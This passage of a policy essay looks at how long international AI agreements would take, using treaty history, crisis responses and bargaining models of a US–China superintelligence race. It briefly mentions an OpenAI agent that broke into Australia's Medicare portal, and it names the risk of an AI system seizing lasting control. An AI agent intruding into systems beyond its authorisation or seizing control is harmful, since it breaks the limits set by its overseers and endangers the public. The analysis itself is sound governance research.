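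That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants inspectors in data centres. But the work came out of a two-day research event, and counting mechanisms is a crude way to measure how intrusive they are. Governments that strongly opposed the inspections may also have refused to sign, in which case they would not appear in the gap. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also urge caution in applying the result to AI, because companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with looser rules.

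They suspect that domestic politics explains most of the gap. Their data cannot show this, so they rely on individual cases and earlier research. In the US, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. In 2019 President Trump withdrew the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty. In China, delay seems to come more from strategic calculation and from bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. In any country, a longer wait makes it more likely that a new government will take office before the vote.

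### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons and has its own inspectors, which makes it one of the best models for a strong AI treaty. It was also very slow to build. Talks began in 1968, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Negotiators soon dealt with biological weapons separately, because many governments thought these had little military use and would be easier to give up. States signed the biological treaty in 1972 with no means of verification, and 25 years later they were still trying to add one.

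The two Cold War blocs disagreed about how far chemical weapons inspections should go, and relations between them worsened in the late 1970s. Negotiators agreed on the basic structure of a draft in 1984. In separate talks from 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged detailed figures on their stockpiles and committed to verified destruction. Iraq's gas attacks during its war with Iran made the negotiations more urgent, as did the fear of further attacks in the Gulf War of 1991. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992.

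UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiation on the Chemical Weapons Convention, half of SIPRI's total. When negotiations ended, inspections were still almost five years away. States signed the convention in January 1993, but it could enter into force only 180 days after the 65th ratification. That ratification came at the end of October 1996, so the convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

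Governments made good use of the years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. *Preparatory Commission*, by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), records that a commission spent 1993 to 1997 setting up the OPCW as the convention's inspection body. Leklem, in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational*, reported that member states approved more than 70 decisions at their first meeting in May 1997, most of which the commission had already taken. By then the OPCW had 165 staff and another 138 inspectors. At the end of May, a month after the convention took effect, OPCW spokesmen said it was ready to inspect, and it planned its first routine inspections for June.

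Russia, which had the largest stockpile, came to that first meeting only as an observer. According to the Acronym Institute, its deputy foreign minister blamed "an extremely difficult economic situation", since destroying the weapons would cost billions of dollars. Russia ratified that November.

Destroying the weapons took much longer. The convention gave states ten years, with up to five more in exceptional cases. In 1997 the United States expected to finish between 2005 and 2007, but it first had to build special plants, some despite local opposition. It destroyed its last chemical weapon in July 2023.

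### Thirteen years to reach a mandate

Negotiators working on chemical weapons had a mandate to write a treaty, but governments needed 13 years to reach the drafting stage for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2013 they agreed to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They agreed to start drafting on 21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to write an international instrument. Governments will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

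The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was still no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

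Governments could have chosen a faster timetable. Seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The committee chair later proposed spreading 30 days over two years. Diplomats need time between sessions to consult their governments, but the drafting work does not require a schedule that slow. There was also general support, since 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons in October.

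If the experts finished at the end of 2028 and governments immediately adopted their text as a binding protocol, the protocol would enter into force around the end of 2030, assuming ratification took the median time on KEI's list. That would be seventeen years after governments first agreed to talk, and the United States and Russia could still refuse to join.

### The price of going faster

Governments have moved much faster outside that forum. In October 1996, after the CCW's members had failed to agree on a ban on antipersonnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to sign one by the end of 1997. They agreed on the text in September 1997 and signed it that December. Forty ratifications brought the treaty into force on 1 March 1999, 29 months after the invitation. Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Talks began in February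 2007, and the treaty entered into force in August 2010.

This speed was possible partly because campaigners had been pressing for a landmine ban since 1992 and neither treaty required a standing corps of inspectors. But the main reason was that no single government had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions in the final landmine talks, but the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. It could not block the text, so it declined to sign.

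The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, and their absence later weakened the membership. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland began to withdraw from the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. The remaining members carry on, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) mentions a meeting on cluster munitions in Laos that autumn. The bans also influenced some countries that never joined, at least for a time. The United States restricted its use of landmines for years, though it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

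The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions were probably worthwhile even without Russia. Mines injure people where armies lay them, so each country that gives them up makes some people safer. But one major developer outside an agreement can be enough to keep everyone else racing to build dangerous AI. A hundred willing governments could quickly agree on how their own police forces use AI, and that might be well worth doing, but they could do little about a race between American and Chinese companies.

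### What AI could speed up

AI could shorten the groundwork most. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts and studied ten arms-control treaties. In most cases, people had worked on technical definitions and verification methods for years or decades before formal talks began. The drafts then went unused until political conditions were favourable. A ministry with a capable AI might produce equivalent drafts in a week.

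However, if drafts are usually ready before governments are willing to agree, producing them faster does not bring the treaty forward. Governments had plenty of proposals on autonomous weapons but lacked Russian and American consent. AI would save years only if governments suddenly became willing to agree and nobody had prepared a draft. That could well happen with AI risk, where one frightening incident might change minds within weeks. Even then, ministers would need officials who understood the drafts well enough to defend them.

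Once talks begin, AI can translate proposals overnight and suggest compromise wording. It could also shorten the legal clean-up of the text, which Moser and Rose note is one reason trade deals are signed weeks or months after they are agreed. Small delegations might benefit most. Bennett found that poorer countries often lack the staff to participate fully, and that small groups do most of the detailed negotiating, sometimes late at night. AI could provide expert advice in parallel sessions that a small delegation's diplomats cannot all attend.

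AI can also estimate which offers the other side might accept. In 2022 Meta tested an AI called Cicero on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in its online league. Current models are far more capable. But Diplomacy players all know what counts as winning, and they don't need a government's permission to move. In treaty talks, a model can find a fair compromise in minutes, but negotiators can then wait months for a decision from a reluctant minister.

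Better advice from AI could even prolong some talks. A delegation that used to follow three issues could contest thirty, and every government would be using AI to look for clauses that might hurt its side. Some of those objections would improve the treaty, but answering them would still take time.

A lack of trust may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Bennett concludes that trust helps but is not essential, because states join arms-control treaties when membership serves their interests. Washington and Moscow negotiated the verified destruction of chemical weapons after decades of hostility. States that do not trust each other need good verification, and AI may help design it.

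AI could do less to speed up ratification. It could explain the treaty to legislators, draft the national laws the treaty requires and cut some of the red tape Lang describes. Korula's review also lists better translation among the factors that earlier research linked to how quickly states accept treaties. But faster briefings will not change the votes of senators who oppose a treaty, and AI does not affect the dates of the elections that could replace them.

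Governments can avoid a ratification vote, but the resulting agreement may be easier to leave. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made it a political agreement so that it would not need the Senate's approval, and President Trump left it three years later. Negotiators can also speed up a treaty by letting states apply it provisionally before it enters into force, or by requiring few ratifications. The Outer Space Treaty required only five and was in force within ten months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. These choices can shorten or lengthen the process by years without any help from AI.

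AI could write training material for inspectors and compare thousands of declarations with other records. It could do much less to shorten the time needed for buildings, equipment and security checks on staff. The American destruction plants suggest that any duty involving construction could take a long time to carry out.

### How many months that saves

A rough calculation can test whether two years is realistic. Excluding the safeguards agreements, Guest's groups average 40 months to signature. KEI's median adds about 22 months before entry into force, and the OPCW's experience suggests two more months before the first inspection, for a total of 64 months. How the work divides within each period is a guess, and "with AI" assumes very capable help.

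| Part of the work | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, translation and technical options | 14 months | 2 months |
| Bargaining and consulting governments at home | 26 months | 26 months |
| National laws and paperwork for ratification | 6 months | 1 month |
| Parliamentary votes and waiting for other states | 16 months | 16 months |
| First inspection, with staff already trained | 2 months | 2 months |
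| **Total** | **64 months** | **47 months** |

Saving 17 months with AI would be very valuable, but the total is still almost twice the two years in the worked example. If governments began using AI's help in the middle of 2028, as in that example, the agreement would be working around the middle of 2032, about two and a half years late. A better AI would hardly change this, because 44 months of other work would remain even if it did all the drafting and paperwork instantly. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

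If governments were frightened enough to halve the 42 months that go into bargaining, votes and waiting, the job would take 43 months without AI and 26 months with it, which is close to two years. The two-year figure is therefore possible, but it assumes both a very good AI and a scare, and nobody can plan when a scare will happen. It also assumes that somebody trains the inspectors while parliaments are still voting, as the commission in The Hague did in the four years before the OPCW opened.

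## What crises have built and what had to be in place first

The estimate of about two years for an inspection agreement assumed a scare that would halve the time governments spend on bargaining, votes and waiting. Some past disasters sped governments up far more than that, and others hardly at all. Much of the difference came from what governments already had in place when the disaster struck.

### The case that institutions need a crisis

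Chesterman argues that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The League of Nations came out of the First World War, the United Nations out of the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If he is right, campaigns for a strong AI treaty before a crisis will probably fail.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make a similar argument for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They consider binding global limits on AI close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could do so by domestic law. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A crisis could change both positions by leaving less time for decisions, weakening those who can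 veto them, and making inaction look worse than cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for a crisis, though they do not hope for one.

Later events fit the argument loosely. The companies' White House commitment and the US–China incident channel both came after a summer of AI incidents. So far, small crises have been followed by weak institutions, and it is unclear how much the incidents influenced the US–China agreement.

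People who work on AI risk call an event of this kind a *warning shot* if it makes a much larger danger believable while leaving people able to respond. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why a shock is not enough by itself. He had interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in American health and transport policy, and concluded that three things happen more or less separately: officials recognise a problem, specialists work out solutions, and political conditions shift with elections and the public mood. When all three come together, a *policy window* opens briefly, and people who already have a proposal can push it through. Without a proposal or political support, the window closes and little changes.

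Kingdon was describing a single national government. A treaty needs policy windows to open in several countries at once, which must happen much less often. An AI accident that terrifies US officials might look to Chinese officials like an American problem, or even an opportunity.

| Shock | What already existed | What followed | Time from shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, March 1979 | IAEA | Guidelines, but no treaty | 5 to 6 years |
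| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Framework treaty and UN negotiating forum | Signature of the Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | IAEA and its guidelines | Adoption of two conventions | 5 months |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Regular meetings of G20 finance ministers | First G20 leaders' summit | 2 months |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Adoption of the Pandemic Agreement, still not open for signature | 64 months |

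### Two nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a reactor core at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. The building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and nobody was physically hurt. Sigvard Eklund, who led the IAEA, then proposed two international conventions, one to require states to report nuclear accidents promptly and another to help them assist each other afterwards. The agency's board rejected both and settled for guidelines. Several governments insisted that nuclear safety was a national responsibility.

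Seven years later, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. This time governments wanted what Eklund had proposed. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the board decided on 21 May to have two conventions drafted, and experts from 62 countries agreed on both texts by consensus between 21 July and 15 August. The IAEA's member states adopted them on 26 September. The convention on notification took effect a month later, and the one on assistance in February 1987.

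The drafters had a great deal to work from. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* lists an IAEA plan for emergency assistance from 1959, an agreement with four Nordic countries from 1963, and model agreements from 1967. Guidelines issued in 1984 and 1985, after Three Mile Island, covered the same two subjects as the conventions. The Soviet Union was already a member of the IAEA, which mattered because it might well have refused to attend a conference that Washington had called to discuss a Soviet disaster. The drafters also made entry into force easy by requiring the consent of only three states.

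Three Mile Island therefore contributed to the response to Chernobyl, even though it produced no treaty. It also led American nuclear operators to found an institute that inspected their plants and compared their safety records. After Chernobyl, operators around the world modeled a global association on that institute.

The conventions of 1986 were quick to write partly because they required so little. A state must report a release that could affect radiation safety in another country, but in practice it makes the first judgment of whether the release is serious enough. Reporting other nuclear accidents is optional, because nuclear-armed states did not want to reveal military information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium that had probably come from the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state reported one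 under the notification convention. The levels were too low to harm people in other countries, so Russia may not have had to report anything.

After Chernobyl, the IAEA gained a larger safety programme and a central role in emergencies. But in 1986 its members also reaffirmed that each state is responsible for the safety of its own reactors, and that principle has been hard to change since. A convention on how states should run their reactors took until 1994, and it relies on governments reviewing one another's reports, without inspectors. After a comparable AI accident, governments might quickly agree to warn each other about the next one. The speed of the 1986 conventions is much weaker evidence that governments would quickly limit what developers may build.

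### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme brought experts together in 1977 and opened treaty talks in 1982. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. They also agreed to work towards a protocol that would set limits.

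Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The discovery was frightening, and governments already had a new framework treaty and a forum in which their negotiators knew one another. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had firmly established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. Wilkinson and colleagues include a clear and undeniable problem among the features that make a crisis productive, but the ozone case suggests that governments can act on a strong suspicion, at least if they have spent ten years discussing the science. That is encouraging for AI, because investigators may need months to work out why a system failed.

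Industry was less ready to replace CFCs than many accounts of the protocol suggest. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped because there was no market for them. In 1986 it said it could have some on sale in about five years if regulation created a market. That prospect was enough for it to stop opposing international limits. The protocol also favoured big chemical companies, which could afford to develop and sell the substitutes.

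Some of those substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase them down only decades later, in 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment to the protocol. Wilkinson and colleagues use Kigali to show the value of a ready-made draft, since an American-led text existed years before governments were willing to adopt it. But the first proposals dated from 2009, and no disaster prompted the 2016 agreement, so Kigali is better evidence that a mature institution can make large changes without a crisis.

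### COVID-19

When WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, it already had binding health regulations, and there were already organisations to fund and distribute vaccines. But governments had not agreed on who would get scarce vaccines first.

In April 2020, WHO and its partners began improvising COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines in bulk and share them among rich and poor countries. COVAX had to raise money while wealthy governments were already signing contracts with manufacturers for their own populations. In spring 2021, India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports to deal with its own outbreak. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. It still got vaccines to many countries that would otherwise have waited longer, but the manufacturers and the governments that could pay early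 had most of the power.

In December 2021 governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines and treatments. States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished.

As of December 2026, the PABS annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement is not finished. Governments missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries want samples and data to stay under national or regional control, and they want manufacturers to sign contracts before getting access. The European Union has proposed a rival model. A negotiating round in September ended without consensus, and some delegations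 saw "no reason" to rush (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). At the start of the November round, WHO's director-general told negotiators, "You do not need to design a perfect system for all time" (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). They ended that round still aiming for May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

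If they succeed, sixty states must then ratify the agreement. That usually takes just under two years, so the agreement would take effect around the spring of 2029, more than nine years after WHO declared the emergency. The United States, which has left WHO, would probably not take part.

Wilkinson and colleagues blame the poor response on disputes over the origin of the virus, low public trust, and WHO's lack of enforcement powers. I think what the treaty requires of governments also contributed.

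The conventions that followed Chernobyl required states to share information and help each other, which burdened most of them little. The Pandemic Agreement partly concerns who gets scarce vaccines, and poorer countries learned from the 2021 shortage to demand guarantees before they share anything. An agreement to slow AI development would also be a heavy burden, so its negotiators should expect talks more like those on the pandemic annex than those after Chernobyl.

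Governments amended WHO's existing health regulations sooner, in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not objected. The regulations already had an amendment procedure that did not require each state to ratify changes.

### Planning during a war

Wartime planners had years to work on the institutions of 1944 and 1945. The economist John Maynard Keynes drafted a British plan for a world monetary system in September 1941. Harry Dexter White began an American plan at the US Treasury that December. Both governments published their plans in 1943, and their experts settled most of the differences before delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. In three weeks the delegates agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank.

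Even with that preparation, the last stage was rushed. Keynes later complained that delegates had to sign before they had seen a clean copy of the text. The American plan prevailed on most of the disputed points because the United States would supply much of the money. The United States also received enough IMF votes to block changes to the founding agreement, and still has enough today. The system took years to work as intended. Most western European countries did not let holders freely exchange their currencies for dollars until the end of 1958.

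The planners also wanted a trade organisation, but the US Congress never approved it. A provisional tariff agreement, which governments began applying in 1948, did much of the organisation's intended work until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

Planning for the UN followed a similar course. State Department officials were working on a successor to the League of Nations by 1942, and could learn from the League's failures. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China prepared the main proposals in 1944. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled how the Security Council would vote. When fifty countries met in San Francisco that April, many of the smaller ones objected to the veto. The great powers made clear that there would be no UN without it. Each permanent member can also veto any amendment to the UN Charter, so none can lose its veto without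 agreeing to it.

Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Few of them knew about the atomic bomb, and the Charter does not mention nuclear weapons. The UN set up a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, but it soon deadlocked, and the IAEA opened only in 1957. This is the best historical argument for deferral. Even excellent planners can miss the technology that matters most, and the voting rules they choose may outlast their assumptions by eighty years.

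But waiting until 1946 would probably have been worse. The wartime alliance was already breaking down, and the Soviet Union, which had attended Bretton Woods, never joined the IMF. The UN included both the United States and the Soviet Union because its planners finished while the two were still allies.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Central banks responded fastest. Banks outside the United States had borrowed heavily in dollars, and by 2008 they could not renew the loans. The US Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks, which passed them on to their own commercial banks. In these swap lines, the foreign central bank provides its own currency in exchange and later reverses the trade at the same exchange rate. The Federal Reserve opened the first two lines in December 2007. By the end of October 2008 it had fourteen and had removed the limits on several of the largest. Lending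 peaked at more than $500 billion.

No parliament had to vote on this. The Federal Reserve had used swap lines since 1962 and already had the legal power to create more. The officials involved also knew each other well. The Fed improvised the scale and the list of partners.

That list gave the Federal Reserve a lot of power. Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore got swap lines, but other countries that asked did not. China was not on the list, and in December 2008 it began building its own network. The American lines expired in early 2010, reopened a few months later, and became permanent for six central banks in 2013.

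Political leaders also adapted existing groups during the 2008 financial crisis. Finance ministers and central bank governors from the G20, a group of large economies, had met since 1999. In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, President George W. Bush hosted the group's first meeting of heads of government. The following April, the leaders turned a small forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules. New international standards on how much capital banks must hold followed in 2010.

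Wilkinson and colleagues treat the response to the 2008 financial crisis as their main example of success, but point out that poorer countries had little say in the new rules. The G20's membership has been hard to change. Officials chose the members in 1999, when the G20 was a much less important forum, and the African Union got a seat only in 2023.

One explanation for the success is that all major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at the same time. That overstates how evenly the harm fell. Chinese, Canadian and Australian banks came through fairly well, and China suffered mainly because its exports collapsed. China cooperated anyway because a worldwide depression would have hurt it badly. An AI crisis may not need to harm Washington and Beijing in the same way to make them cooperate, provided both expect to lose if it continues.

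### What goes wrong when governments improvise

Negotiators usually gain speed by leaving others out. Four governments wrote the main proposals for the UN, and the G20 excluded most of the world's countries. A small group may be the only one that can act in time. An AI deal between the United States and China might be worth having even if no other country helped write it. But the countries left out would have to live with the result for decades, and could reasonably refuse to help enforce it.

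People building institutions in a hurry also copy existing ones. Watanabe reports that by 1987 the UN Environment Programme had proposed conventions on chemical accidents modelled on the two nuclear ones. Copying can work well, as the nuclear operators' association shows, but it is riskier when the original depended on something the new field lacks. A rule on reporting nuclear accidents is easier to enforce because fallout crosses borders and neighbours can detect it. Australia had no such warning when an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, and depended on the company to tell it.

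Emergency measures get little scrutiny before they take effect, though some is possible even in a panic. The US Treasury's first proposal for rescuing the banks, in September 2008, was about three pages long. It asked for $700 billion and would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury spent it. Congress rejected one version and passed a much longer one two weeks after the original request.

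The UN response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had several of these faults. Seventeen days after the attacks, the fifteen members of the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. The resolution had no end date and did not define terrorism, which made it easier for governments to use the new laws against their opponents. The case also shows that the Council can bind every state in under three weeks if it already has the legal power and none of its five permanent members objects. The United States and China each have a veto, so the same route is open for AI if the two agree.

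Powers that governments call temporary often stay in place. The swap lines became permanent, which is probably good, and the provisional tariff agreement served for 47 years. An emergency power to shut down AI systems or take over data centres could be much more dangerous, because whoever held it might also control the most capable AI. An expiry date helps only if someone can enforce it against the people who benefit from the power.

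A crisis can also end too quickly for governments to learn much from it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A researcher stopped it that evening by registering a web address. Britain, whose health service had lost £92 million, reorganised its response to cyberattacks. But Wilkinson and colleagues found that little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority to act or a procedure ready.

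Faster change makes this harder. At the tenfold speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the five months that governments needed after Chernobyl would bring as much change as four ordinary years, and the resulting conventions might cover a kind of system that developers had already abandoned. The most serious case is a crisis that nobody can recover from, such as an AI system or a small group of people seizing lasting control, because there would be no chance to investigate what went wrong and try again. Relying on a warning shot means betting that a survivable disaster will come before one of this kind.

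### How far to trust these cases

Researchers choose cases like these because they are famous, and successful institutions are easier to find than failed plans. Wilkinson and colleagues identify four conditions for success from three main cases. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, so three cases cannot show which conditions matter. The cases in this section have the same weakness. Every quick success had an existing institution, but so did some cases without quick success. WHO existed before COVID-19, and the IAEA was more than twenty years old at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, which produced no treaty.

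The claim that major institutions require a crisis is also hard to test, because some crisis precedes almost every institution. Governments agreed on the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a prior disaster in either place, though Cold War fears helped. Chesterman's claim is about the institutions of global order, which may exclude such narrow treaties. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a crisis makes agreements requiring sacrifices more likely and that governments then mostly use what they already have.

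### Preparing a design without adopting it

Governments rejected Eklund's conventions in 1979 because there was too little political support. A strong AI treaty probably has too little support today as well, given President Trump's opposition.

But a government can help prepare a design without promising to adopt it. The IAEA kept working on guidelines after its board had refused a treaty, and those guidelines made the conventions of 1986 much easier to write. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, with modular draft agreements that governments can adapt to different crises and questions such as enforcement left for later. They also want states to agree in advance on the main obligations, which is much harder and is difficult to reconcile with their view that the major powers are deadlocked. Drafts that set out two or three options for each disputed obligation would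 be more realistic.

Some preparation needs no treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. Governments could give national AI safety institutes formal emergency duties and the money to carry them out. But the institutes' network has a serious gap because China was not a founding member. The IAEA was useful in 1986 largely because the Soviet Union already belonged to it.

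Designs prepared before a crisis can be bad. Several of the surveillance powers that Congress approved six weeks after the September 2001 attacks came from proposals it had earlier declined to adopt. AI companies and security agencies can also keep drafts ready for the next crisis. Publishing proposals early, as Britain and the United States did with their monetary plans more than a year before Bretton Woods, gives critics time to find the faults.

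The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents took effect 184 days after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986. AI will make drafts easier to produce, which raises the question of how much of that time a better draft would have saved.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Explosion to the board's decision to seek conventions | 25 |
| Wait for the experts' meeting | 61 |
| Experts' meeting | 25 |
| Review and adoption | 42 |
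| Adoption to entry into force | 31 |
| **Total** | **184** |

AI would have saved a lot of time if it had removed both the experts' meeting and the wait for it, though 98 of the 184 days would have remained. Governments with nothing to build on would save more. But the 184-day timeline depended on an organisation that both Cold War blocs had joined, staff whom both sides trusted, and a board with the authority to call the meeting. Governments had spent almost thirty years building those, and faster drafting could not have produced them in the month after the explosion.

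## Agreements that must be made while the winner is unknown

Crises made several of the agreements in the last section easier to reach, but an agreement that the winner will share gets harder to reach as it becomes clearer who will win. Rivals who could each win may have good reason to promise to share. Once one of them is sure of winning, it gains little from promising anything.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this to superintelligence. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might accept because it would prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

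### When sharing beats gambling

Whether a government has that preference depends on how it values a larger share. In the table below, having everything is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0.

| Value of a share | A sure 20% | A 20% chance of everything | A sure half | A 60% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its square root | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Proportional to its size | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
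| Its square | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The square root fits a government that cares most about survival and prosperity, which a modest share can secure. Such a government values the sure 20% at more than twice the gamble, and would accept any sure share above 4%. Two such governments could agree to take half each even if both were overconfident, because each would refuse only if it put its own chance of winning above 71%.

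If value is proportional to share, a guaranteed 20% is worth the same as a 20% chance of everything, so neither side gains from a deal, and a side that slightly overestimates its chances will refuse one. Two rivals who each think they have a 60% chance of winning will both refuse an even split, even though their chances cannot add up to 120%.

Governments do misjudge their chances of winning. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes how Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but revealing its plan to Russia would have made winning harder. The paper also cites a theorem by Robert Aumann, which implies that fully rational rivals could not keep disagreeing about who would win once each knew the other's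 estimate. AI developers have similar secrets, because each knows its own unreleased models much better than its rivals'.

The last row describes a government that mainly wants to set the rules for everyone. It would turn down half even if it thought its chance of winning was only 30%. Nobody knows which row fits the leaders in Washington and Beijing, or their successors, and the case for an early deal depends heavily on the answer.

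The danger of racing makes sharing more attractive. Suppose value is proportional to share, each rival thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a race that doesn't ruin them both, and a deal would remove the risk of ruin. Each would then accept an even split if it put that risk above one in six. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, finding that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest when the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the others to.

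### How quickly the gains disappear

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) estimates how much two governments would lose by delaying an agreement. In its example, the winner of the race controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Each government values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. With even odds of winning, each would accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, and a deal could give each of them 5,000.

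If one side has probability *p* of winning, the amount left after giving both sides the least they would accept is

**10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))**

| Leader's chance of winning | Units left to divide |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Suppose the odds are even today, and next year's news will make one side a 90% favourite. Neither side knows which it will be, but the gain from a deal will fall to 6,016 units either way. Whatever the starting odds, news that shifts them lowers this gain on average, because a shift away from even odds reduces it by more than an equal shift towards them increases it.

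A favourite may still want to wait, since it expects better terms later. Forethought points out that the weaker side can make up for this by offering it a larger share now. The United States could therefore be well ahead and still have reason to settle. If each side values a share at its square root and the United States has an 80% chance of winning, it would accept 64% or more and China would accept 4% or more, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

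These numbers also partly support deferral, since most of the gain survives until one side is a strong favourite, after which it disappears quickly. But an intelligence explosion could raise the leader's odds of winning from 60% to 99% within months. In the test for safe deferral, N would be the date when the leader becomes confident of winning.

### Why would the winner keep its promise?

Even a deal that both sides want can fail because one of them will later have a reason to break it. Bargaining theorists call this the *commitment problem*. A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how it can lead to war.

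Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1 a year to whoever holds all of it. Each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A war would inflict losses worth 2 on each state. Today each has an even chance of winning, but by next year one will be strong enough to win 95% of the time.

| Outcome for the weakening state | Value |
|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 |
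| Half the territory for ever | 5 |
| Half this year, nothing afterwards | 0.5 |

Both states would prefer a permanent even split to war. But next year the weakening state would give up everything rather than fight, because fighting would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5. The stronger state will then be able to demand everything, and nobody can stop it. Even if the stronger state handed over all the territory this year, the weakening state would get only 1, so it attacks now. It attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and Fearon stresses that this requires no misunderstanding or unusual greed.

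*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power are the common cause of preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory. An intelligence explosion could cause a larger and faster shift than any of the historical ones.

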